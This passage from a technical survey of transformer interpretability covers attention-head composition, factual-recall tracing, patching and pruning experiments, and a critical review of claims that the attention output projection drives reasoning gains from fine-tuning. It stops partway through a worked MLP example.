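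These products complicate any claim about a single attention matrix. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output block leaves the head's behaviour the same, so the behaviour doesn't determine either matrix on its own. Destroying either matrix in a test, or updating either with LoRA, changes the same product. The two still aren't interchangeable in practice. In Llama 3, four heads share each value matrix, so changing it alters four products, while changing one head's output block alters only one.

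### How later heads use what earlier heads wrote

The input to a later head includes everything that earlier heads added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this can matter:

- **Query composition.** An earlier head's output changes the query at the destination, and so changes where the later head attends.
- **Key composition.** An earlier head's output changes the key at a source position, and so changes which later positions attend to it.
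- **Value composition.** The later head picks up what the earlier head wrote and moves it on. The pair then acts like one longer-range head, with attention pattern A^h2 A^h1 and output-value product W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1.

Their main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that the model has already seen. Suppose "Durs" is followed by "ley" in a text, and "Durs" later appears again. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so it records at "ley" that the token before was "Durs". At the second "Durs", a head in the next layer forms a query for positions that follow a "Durs". The key at "ley" matches that query, so the head attends there, and its output-value product raises the score of "ley" as the next token. These heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

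Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, removed each kind of composition separately in a model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. The model saw two names, then one of them again, and had to produce the name that had not been repeated. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to just one of the second layer's query, value or key matrices at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query matrix, 93% for the value matrix and 27% for the key matrix.

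Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the first two cuts seem to have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information. A model with two heads in a single layer also solved the task perfectly, so composition was not the only solution. Still, the experiment shows that a later head can depend heavily on an earlier one, so fine-tuning the earlier head could change where the later head attends.

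### Tracing a fact from the subject to the prediction

Information moves between positions only through attention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this fact to trace how models recall facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers) prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple", and kept about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly.

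Geva and colleagues' method, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another. Before the softmax, they set the chosen attention scores to −∞ in every head, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"). Information blocked at one layer could cross at a neighbouring one, so they blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

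Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation before information about the subject. The subject's last token mattered most, since blocking its other tokens usually did not change the prediction.

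Part of the 60% drop, however, comes from blocking attention to the first token. Models of this kind often depend on attending to that token, whatever it is, and in many prompts the subject comes first. When the experimenters left attention to the first position open, blocking the rest of the subject cut the probability by up to 40%. The order of the two peaks stayed the same.

Next, they examined what information the subject position held by the time attention moved it to the last position. They decoded the subject position's residual stream with the logit lens and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose with depth to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP sublayers at this position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention sublayers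 cut it by less than 30%. The early MLPs seem to supply most of these associations before attention moves anything to the last position.

Attention then seems to select the attribute that the prompt asks for. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of prompts, the model's final answer was the top token decoded from a vector that at least one attention sublayer wrote to the last position. For MLP sublayers, the figure was 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. The answer was usually not prominent at the subject position, where its average rank was about 1,000, so the heads did more than copy the top-ranked token across.

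Some of the knowledge needed for this step is in the heads' own weights. Multiplying a head's W_OV by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table of which output tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given input token. When attention extracted the answer, some head's table listed it among the top ten entries for a subject token in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. The table is approximate because a head in an upper layer receives a heavily processed stream instead of the original embedding.

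This division between MLPs and attention may not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-based models but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention. Findings about where GPT-2 recalls facts are therefore weak evidence about which component of a Qwen model to edit or fine-tune.

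### Changing where a head attends, or what it delivers

Knockout removes both the attention weight and the content that would have moved between positions. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, used activation patching to separate the two. They studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times in succession. Some were small models trained to follow arrows between the nodes of a graph. They also lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, to read who passes a letter to whom and say who holds it after a given number of transfers.

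The test uses two runs with different rules. In run 1 the model has reached C, and the prompt says that C leads to D, so the answer is D. In run 2 the model has reached A, which leads to B, so the answer is B. Run 2's prompt also says that C leads to E. With α for a head's attention pattern and V for its values, the experimenters replaced run 2's head output, α₂V₂, in two ways:

pattern patch: α₁V₂

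output patch: α₁V₁

The pattern patch makes run 2 attend to the entry for C but keeps run 2's own content, so the answer should become E. The output patch also copies run 1's content, so the answer should become D. E is an especially informative result because neither run gives that answer without a patch.

| Patched into run 2 | Expected answer | Graph models | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern only | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
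| Whole head output | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The attention pattern alone usually determined which entry the model used. Wu and colleagues patched one head in the graph models and sixteen in Ouro, using separate data to select the heads. The results for the graph models include only cases where the model had correctly decoded the current and next nodes before the patch.

They also tested whether a change in the attention pattern could account for a learned change in behaviour. They trained a linear layer to adjust the stream between loops, keeping the model's own weights frozen. This adjustment raised Ouro's score on eight-transfer questions from 0 to 251 correct out of 256. Copying only the resulting attention patterns into the unadjusted model gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none. In the graph models, the adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 99.7%, but copying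 the patterns raised it only to 61.6%, about 37% of the gain.

In Ouro, redirecting the selected heads was nearly enough to produce the new behaviour, with no change to the content they read. This may be less true of ordinary transformers, because a looped model has to use the same weights for different steps, which could make it rely more on attention patterns to tell the steps apart. The experiment also does not show whether fine-tuning the query and key matrices would find the same solution.

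### A position can hold more than attention moves

Probes can find information at a position that attention never takes from it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show this in a task with a known formula. They trained small ten-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and return that digit of N written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the formula divides 255 by 16 to get 15.94 and rounds down to 15. It then divides 15 by 16 and takes the remainder, which is 15. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

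Based on the formula, a model might compute B^D first, then N/B^D, then the rounded quotient. Linear probes found all three at the position of the token for D, which comes after N and B in the prompt and can attend to both. A probe for B^D had an R² of 1.00 (a perfect fit) in the first layer, and probes for the two quotients reached 0.96 in the third. These results are consistent with the model computing the quotient at this position and then sending it to the output.

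Darade and Thorat first tested whether the output needed anything from the D position by blocking the output positions from attending to it. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 0) left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91.04%. Also blocking it in layer 1 cut accuracy to 35.06%. The important transfer therefore happens very early, but the quotients are also fairly easy to decode by then, so timing alone doesn't show what information is transferred.

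To find out, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions receive from the D position with those from another prompt. The other prompt differed in just one of N, B or D, and always had a different correct answer. Everything else came from the original prompt.

| What differed in the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
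| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

A quotient computed from a different N never changed the answer, as it should have if the output used the quotient from this position. The route carried the value of D but nothing about N or B that affected behaviour, even though a probe could read quantities that depend on all three.

A second experiment supported the same conclusion. The researchers searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task and found one that kept 93.4% accuracy with about 20% of the candidate connections. In this set, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. The researchers didn't determine how the output positions combine the three, so the model might still carry out the formula there.

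The quotients are present at the D position even though the model doesn't use them there. Part of the explanation is that probes could already decode them fairly well from untrained networks with random weights. Darade and Thorat also suggest that, because a layer applies the same weights at every position, computation that is useful at the output may leave related quantities elsewhere as a by-product. Shared weights are also a problem for fine-tuning, because an engineer can patch a single position, but updating a matrix changes what it does at every position.

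### How deep into the model attention is needed

By some depth, the last position may already have collected the information needed for the answer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, looked for this depth in three 32-layer models. They asked for the capital of Italy but replaced the stream at "Italy" with the stream at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in the lower or middle layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third.

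They also froze the earlier positions, so that every layer above a chosen one received the same earlier version of those positions' streams. For capitals, freezing the top half of the layers did little harm. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that skipping a late layer at earlier tokens hardly affects later tokens.

Arithmetic gave a different result. In Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, freezing the earlier positions for the top half of the layers left accuracy on one-digit sums about the same. Replacing their streams with noise was harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance regardless of the layer where the skipping began. The upper layers apparently still read the numbers from the earlier positions, but further processing at those positions is unnecessary. Skipping attention is a zero ablation, though, so missing information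 may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

Other researchers remove attention sublayers one by one to reduce the compute needed to run a model, so the stream passes straight to the MLP. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) did this without retraining the model, starting with the sublayers whose output was most similar to their input. These were mostly in the later layers. The table gives accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

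| Model (attention sublayers) | None removed | 4 removed | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 76.3% | 76.0% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 81.5% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 56.4% |
| Mistral 7B (32) | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3 4B (36) | 80.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 8B (36) | 83.5% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 57.6% |

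The Llama and Mistral models lost little performance until about a third of the sublayers were gone, while the Qwen models declined sooner. Two other pruning methods had similar limits. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) removed about 12 attention sublayers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before accuracy fell. *GatePrune* (2025), which chooses sublayers from the query and key weights without running any text through the model, removed up to 16 from Llama models while keeping their average score on seven tasks within 1.5 percentage points of the original.

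Removing MLP sublayers does far more damage than removing attention sublayers. Tropeano and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing four MLP sublayers cut Mistral's MMLU score from over 60% to under 30%, while removing 12 attention sublayers left it above 60%. Four MLP sublayers have only about 40% more parameters than 12 attention sublayers, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

Stable accuracy can also hide changes in how a model reaches its answers. When Tropeano and colleagues removed one attention sublayer from Llama 3 8B, its accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions stayed at 82%. They then deleted the words an explanation method had ranked most important to each answer. This lowered the original model's confidence by 0.38 on average, but the pruned model's by only 0.09. With four sublayers removed, the drop was 0.34, so the measure is erratic. Removing more sublayers also made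 confidence a poorer guide to accuracy in the Llama and Mistral models.

Removing heads in the middle layers may do more harm than removing heads elsewhere. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, scored heads by whether their activity over time suggested that they combine information or merely preserve it. In Qwen3 8B, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, removing the top-scoring combining heads hurt reasoning most, removing random heads hurt it less, and removing the preserving heads hurt it least. The scores use only the length of each head's output, which reveals little about its content, but they predicted which removals would do the most harm.

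The spare attention in later layers doesn't seem to be just a result of how existing models were trained. *ShishuLM* (2025) trained small models from scratch without attention in their top layers. Leaving it out made predictions worse, but with enough MLPs added to restore the original parameter count, models with two-thirds of the attention sublayers matched or slightly beat the full versions. Performance dropped substantially when models had fewer than about half of the attention sublayers.

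How many attention sublayers a model can lose also depends on what it has to produce. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) studied models that turn a whole document into one vector for search, and found that attention mattered more in them than in models that generate text. E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for search, uses the vector at the last token, so attention must bring information from the entire document to that position. After losing attention sublayers, the model could no longer distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones, but it largely kept this ability after losing MLPs. Models that average the vectors from all positions were less affected by the loss of attention.

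## The attention output projection and the claim that it dominates reasoning

Everything that attention brings to a position enters the residual stream through the output projection. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) hypothesise that in a model that reasons well, this matrix is "the single or at least the most important module" behind the ability. They also conjecture that the other matrices mainly support ordinary conversation.

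Reasoning here means solving hard problems, mainly in mathematics, by writing out the working before the answer. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with a reasoning model, which is the same network after further training on worked solutions. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on solutions from its own large model, R1, and released the fine-tuned models.

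If the hypothesis is right, engineers could teach a model to reason by training about 5% of its weights. Shao and Wu's four tests suggest that training the output projection contributes substantially to teaching a model to reason, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it matters more than the rest of the model.

### How far each matrix moved

The first test subtracts the base model's weights from the reasoning model's and measures the size of the difference for each matrix in each layer:

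distance(W) = ‖ W_reasoning − W_base ‖

In the pairs with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projection moved at least twice as far as any other matrix. It also moved furthest in the pairs with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and second furthest in the pair with 1.5 billion. The distance adds up the changes in all of a matrix's entries, so it tends to be greater for large matrices, but the output projection moved further than MLP matrices several times its size.

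Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by the weight's original value. The ratios formed a single peak around zero in every other matrix, but two peaks in the output projection. The output projection clearly changed in an unusual way, but the change may not be related to reasoning, because the same training also taught the models a new format, a new style and more mathematics.

Later studies of other training methods did not find the same pattern. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. They found that no single matrix type consistently changed most across layers, and they contrast this with Shao and Wu's result. However, they divide each change by the original size of the matrix, so the two results are not strictly comparable.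 *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that under reinforcement learning, the matrices that changed most included both attention and MLP matrices and varied with the model and the task. The output projection may change this much only when a model is fine-tuned on another model's solutions.

### Why the value and output matrices are hard to separate

Distance is also a poor guide to how much a change matters, because a head's value and output matrices act only through their product, W_OV. Training changes that product by:

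ΔW_OV = ΔW_O W_V + W_O ΔW_V + ΔW_O ΔW_V

The effect of changing either matrix depends on the other one, and the last term depends on both changes at once.

Suppose a head has just one value weight, 4, and one output weight, 0.5, so their product is 2. Training could raise the product to 2.2 by adding 0.05 to the output weight or 0.4 to the value weight. Both changes have the same effect on the head's output, although the change to the value weight is eight times as large.

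The starting values also affect which weight moves more. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so simple gradient descent would take a step eight times as large on the output weight as on the value weight. Optimisers such as Adam would reduce this imbalance by evening out the step sizes. Still, a large movement in W_O could partly reflect how pretraining happened to divide the product between the two matrices.

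The overlap is exact for biases, the constants that some models add after a matrix multiplication. Adding a constant b to every value vector changes a head's weighted average by exactly b, because the attention weights sum to one. The output projection then turns b into W_O b, which an output bias could add directly. *BEFT* (2025) derives this equivalence and supports it by fine-tuning each bias separately.

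Studies that leave out the output projection tend to credit the value projection. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) compared LoRA updates to the query, key and value projections on four datasets, and attributed 44% to 48% of the total attention effect to the value projection. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a result from the original LoRA paper, in which adapting only the value projection did about as well as adapting all the attention matrices on WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries. Because the value and output projections work together, an experiment that includes only one of them may credit it with their combined effect.

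### Transplanting one kind of matrix

In their second test, Shao and Wu copied one kind of matrix from the reasoning model into the base model, in every layer and with no further training. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek's reasoning version of it, and tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved (of 30) | Average answer length (tokens) |
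|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2,421 |
| Base + reasoning model's output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
| Base + reasoning model's query, key and value projections | 0 | 2,058 |
| Base + reasoning model's MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| Reasoning model | 7 | 11,892 |

The output projections raised accuracy from 0.067 to 0.200, close to the reasoning model's 0.233. The gain is only four problems, though it is surprising that such a crude combination works. If two equally good models disagree on four problems, one of them will solve all four and the other none about one time in eight. Shao and Wu report no classical significance tests.

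The two zeros are even weaker evidence of where reasoning happens, since the base model got only two answers right to begin with. The model with transplanted MLPs kept repeating phrases such as "walking speeds faster", which accounts for its long answers. Its attention matrices had never been trained with these MLPs, so it may have broken down because the parts were incompatible. A part that is essential to reasoning can still fail this test if it depends on changes elsewhere in the model.

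The successful transplant has a similar mismatch, because it combines the reasoning model's W_O with the base model's W_V, giving a product that neither model had. Transplanting the two matrices together would avoid this, but Shao and Wu do not report that test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a cleaner design, moving all four matrices of a head from a late training checkpoint into earlier checkpoints of the same model. The transplant switched the earlier checkpoints from favouring the wrong answer to favouring the right one.

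The benefit also disappeared in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, transplanting the output projections made answers longer but did not notably improve performance on hard mathematics problems. Shao and Wu suspected that the two models' normalisation weights were too different, but the model still failed to reason effectively when they transplanted those weights as well. They suggest that the base model's other weights were incompatible with the new normalisation. That may be right, but the failure would also be expected if reasoning depended on changes throughout the network.

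### Training only some of the matrices

The third test, selective fine-tuning, bears most directly on where fine-tuning should act. Shao and Wu trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions. Every run also trained the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalisation weights, because training failed to converge without the first two. During testing, Shao and Wu prevented the models from finishing early and added "Wait" twice to prompt further reasoning.

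| Matrices trained, besides embeddings and unembedding | Weights trained (billions) | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 0 | 5 | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| None | 1.5 | 6 | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Output | 3.2 | 11 | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Query, key, value and output | 5.6 | 9 | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| All | 32.8 | 11 | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Adding the output projection raised the AIME score from 0.200 to 0.367, the same as training everything. It achieved about three-quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, but only a third on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results, solving 4 AIME problems before training and 8 after training either the output projection or everything. Training was also more than three times as fast at 32 billion parameters.

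These results are good evidence that training the output projection is enough for much of the improvement in mathematics. They don't show that it is the best choice, because no run trained another matrix of similar size on its own. The query projection would have been an easy comparison, since it has as many weights as the output projection in this model. Adding the query, key and value projections brought little further benefit, but they might have done just as well alone. This is especially plausible for the value projection, because training either it or the output projection changes the product of the two.

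The output projection does not seem to be unique in this respect. On most mathematical benchmarks in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), applying LoRA only to the MLPs did about as well as applying it to all layers.

Shao and Wu's full fine-tuning may also have improved the model less than it could have, which would make its score easier to match by training only part of the model. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on s1K-1.1, a related set of 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1. With full fine-tuning, that model reached 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 37% in Shao and Wu's experiment. The comparison is rough because the data and test settings differed.

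Shao and Wu also argue that training only the output projection teaches reasoning, while training everything encourages memorisation. They base this on the training loss, which they say showed clear signs of overfitting when the MLPs were trainable. But a model with ten times as many trainable weights will normally fit its training data more closely, and the fully trained model did at least as well on all three tests.

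### Destroying matrices

In the fourth test, Shao and Wu examined which matrices a model needs for conversation by disabling one kind of matrix in blocks 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers. Disabling any kind of matrix in the earliest or latest layers reduced the output to nonsense. They graded the replies on four levels: I (nonsense), II (grammatical but off topic), III (relevant, but with possible errors in reasoning) and IV (correct reasoning).

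| Matrix | Set to zero | Replaced with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Query | I | I |
| Key | I | I |
| Value | III | II |
| Output | III | III |
| Up | I | I |
| Gate | I | I |
| Down | I | I |

Removing whole layers also gave level I. The grades are for the one conversation shown, a request for a short paragraph on the importance of reading books, though Shao and Wu say they saw similar patterns in others. They conclude that the output projection matters little for conversation and therefore mainly serves reasoning. But that request doesn't test reasoning, so the table gives no evidence that destroying the output projection harms reasoning more than destroying any other part of the model.

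The first column also has fewer independent results than it seems to. With W_V at zero, each head averages vectors of zeros, so attention writes nothing. With W_O at zero, it also writes nothing. The two experiments produce the same network, so their grades had to match. The same goes for the three MLP matrices, since setting any one of them to zero makes the MLP's output zero:

W_down ( SiLU(0) ⊙ W_up y ) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate y) ⊙ 0 ) = 0

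Setting either the query or the key matrix to zero has another effect. Every attention score becomes zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. At position i, each head then writes:

a_i = (1/i) Σ_j W_OV x_j, summed over the positions up to i

The head is still active, but it writes an average of everything so far instead of selecting what is relevant to the current token. The seven rows therefore cover only three experiments: turning attention off, spreading it evenly, and turning the MLP off.

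Spreading a head's attention evenly can do more harm than turning the head off. Suppose a head at the third position could deliver (0, 0) from the first position, (6, 0) from the second and (0, 3) from the third. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token when they have no useful output. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, this head writes (0.06, 0.03). Setting the output matrix to zero changes this only slightly, to (0, 0). Setting the query matrix to zero weights the three positions equally, so the head writes (2, 1), and later layers receive a large vector that they normally would not. Turning off a head that usually writes something large could be worse, but across 26 layers the unwanted averages could easily overwhelm the residual stream.

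The table is therefore consistent with the layer-removal studies, in which models tolerated the loss of many attention sublayers but few MLPs. The output and value projections have the same grades in every column except the one for random replacement, where they differ by one grade on one conversation.

### Editing what a few heads write

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) show that small changes to output projections can affect how a model reasons. They noticed that DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models sometimes write very short working and then get easy problems wrong. They collected solutions to GSM8K problems and averaged the residual stream over the working in each. For each layer, they then subtracted the average for short solutions (under 100 tokens) from the average for long ones (over 1,000 tokens) to get a direction for reasoning length.

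Next, they measured how far each head's average write pointed in the opposite direction, towards short reasoning. The 2% of heads that scored highest were mostly in the middle layers. With v for the unit vector towards short reasoning and W_O^h for a head's block of the output projection, they made this edit:

W_O^h ← (I − v vᵀ) W_O^h

The edit removes only the component along v from the head's output. It changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters and requires no training.

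| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 90.8% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 79.2% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 82.7% |

These are averages over ten runs. The gains on GSM8K are much larger than the variation between runs, but the gains on MATH-500 are not. The edit mainly affected answers that would have been very short. On GSM8K, the shortest 5% of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 77 to 95 tokens on average. Average length over all answers changed little, rising by about 3.5% in the two larger models and falling by 6.7% in the smallest.

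The experiment supports a modest version of Shao and Wu's idea: some heads write a signal that affects reasoning, and an engineer can remove it at the output projection. But the experiment doesn't compare that matrix with the alternatives. Sun and colleagues set out to look for attention heads, and did not edit the MLP down projections in the same way. Pushing the residual stream along the length direction they had measured after the MLPs also controlled how long the models reasoned.

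### Reasoning training as a change in the MLPs

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's reasoning version of it, whose weights Shao and Wu had also compared. They first built a hybrid by replacing the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's. The hybrid kept all of the reasoning model's attention matrices, including the output projections, as well as its embeddings and normalisation weights.

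The hybrid showed little sign of reasoning. It solved 5% of the problems on AIME 2025, and its answers averaged 1,677 tokens, compared with around 13,000 for the reasoning model. Giving the hybrid worked examples or retraining its normalisation weights didn't help much. The retraining result is relevant to Shao and Wu's explanation for their failed 7-billion-parameter transplant, because retraining those weights should have reduced any mismatch.

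Next, they added a small network, called a transcoder adapter, beside each of the base model's MLPs. Each adapter has 8,192 features, and training encourages only a few to be active at a time. In layer l, with the frozen base MLP and normalised input y, the MLP's contribution becomes:

m(l) = MLP_base(y) + T_l(y), where T_l(y) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc y + b_enc) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The adapter is added to the base MLP, so it has to learn how reasoning training changed the MLP's computation. Hu, Ward and colleagues trained the adapters to reproduce the reasoning model's internal activations and predictions, and froze all other weights.

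| Model | Top prediction differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid with base MLPs | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with adapters (most active features) | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training, and they made answers about as long as the reasoning model's. One of the sparser sets of adapters raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from the hybrid's 5% to 26%.

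This shows that the changes outside the MLPs, including those to the output projection, were not enough for reasoning in this model. It doesn't show that the MLP changes alone would be enough, because the adapters always worked alongside the reasoning model's attention. The hybrid is also an imperfect test because its parts are mismatched, as in Shao and Wu's transplants. About 32% of its answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

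Shao and Wu put a reasoning model's MLPs into a base model, which then produced nonsense. Hu, Ward and colleagues put a base model's MLPs into a reasoning model, which then lost its reasoning ability. The models differed in size, but together the results suggest that training changed attention and the MLPs in ways that depend on each other. If so, the reasoning ability can't be attributed to either one alone.

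Ward and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their 32-billion-parameter model. They trained rank-1 LoRA updates on all seven matrices in every layer, using less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model contains, and achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. Removing all the attention updates afterwards lowered performance but left it above the base model's. Removing all the MLP updates lowered it much more, and on one benchmark the model did worse than the base model. Among individual matrices, updates to the gate projection had the largest average effect on the model's predictions. Because the updates were trained together, the experiment measures how much the finished model relied on each. Attention updates trained alone might have learned to do more.

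Some evidence also suggests that reasoning training changes where heads attend. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with its base model on the same text. In the 16 heads that focused most narrowly on particular sentences, the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such difference. Attention patterns depend on the query and key matrices and on the output of earlier layers, so even a clear difference wouldn't single out the output projection as the cause.

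Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Shao and Wu's four tests. Researchers still need to compare separate runs that train the output projection, the query projection and an equally large part of the MLPs, using several random seeds and more than 30 problems.

### Learning to reason or learning to start

Longer answers do not always reflect better reasoning. Hu, Ward and colleagues traced words such as "wait" and "hmm" to about 5,600 adapter features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened answers by more than half, but accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Shao and Wu's output-projection transplant at 7 billion parameters lengthened answers without making them noticeably more accurate.

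The base model may also already have much of the ability to reason. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared the base version of Olmo 3 7B with one trained by reinforcement learning. On their own, the base model solved 41.7% of problems and the trained model 75.1%. When the base model continued from an opening written by the trained model, it solved 77.7%. When the trained model continued from the base model's opening, it solved only 43.7%.

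In that model, most of the benefit of training came from starting the answer the right way. Shao and Wu's models were trained differently, so the result may not carry over. If it does, fine-tuning the output projection could succeed by triggering an ability that depends on the whole network, and a small update elsewhere might trigger it too.

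## The MLP: what it writes and why tuning it can disturb other abilities

The MLPs hold about four-fifths of the weights in a typical layer, and the experiments on reasoning models suggest that much of what fine-tuning teaches ends up in them. But in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught models to count objects and read clocks, and found that training the MLPs damaged the models' other abilities far more than training attention did. They attribute much of the damage to what the MLP writes to the residual stream through its down projection.

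### Keys, values and a worked example

This explanation builds on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They studied an older kind of MLP that has two matrices and no gate. Its output is a sum with one term for each hidden feature:

m = Σ_i ReLU(k_i · y) v_i

The key k_i is a row of the first matrix, and the value v_i is a vector from the second. When the input y points in a similar direction to k_i, the MLP adds v_i to the stream. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas attention computes its keys and values from each text.

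Geva and colleagues studied what activates the keys by taking 160 of them at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as passages ending in "substitutes", and mostly about meaning in the upper layers, such as passages about television shows.

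The values were harder to interpret. If a value stores what tends to come next, the token it raises most should match the word that followed its key's top passage. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. One value in layer 15 raises "each" most, and "each" came next in 68% of the 50 passages that activated its key most, including one that ends with "bees and wasps resemble". Values in lower layers probably write information for later layers to use, which a direct comparison with the vocabulary would miss.

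A single feature also rarely determines a prediction. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's features were active on a typical passage, and in at least 68% of cases the whole MLP's top token was not the top token of any single feature. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these features with those of sparse autoencoders, which are built to extract readable features.

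The gated MLPs in current models have the same structure, except that two matrices set each coefficient:

m = Σ_i c_i d_i, where c_i = SiLU(g_i · y) × (u_i · y)

Here g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of the gate and up projections, and d_i is the i-th column of the down projection. The gate and up projections determine how much of each column the MLP adds, and the down projection determines what the columns contain. If a coefficient is negative, the MLP subtracts the column.

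For a small example, let the stream have two entries, where the first raises the score of "two" and the second raises the score of "bed". The MLP has two hidden features with columns d_1 = (0, 2) and d_2 = (3, 0). The model is captioning a photo of a bedroom, the gate values are 4 and −4, and the up values are 0.5 and 1. The coefficients are then:

c_1 = SiLU(4) × 0.5 = 1.96 and c_2 = SiLU(−4) × 1 = −0.07

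The MLP writes 1.96 × (0, 2) − 0.07 × (3, 0) = (−0.2, 3.9), which strongly favours "bed". Now suppose that an engineer fine-tunes the model to count objects in photos, so number words have to become more likely in answers to counting questions. Training could achieve this in several ways, and they have different effects on the caption:
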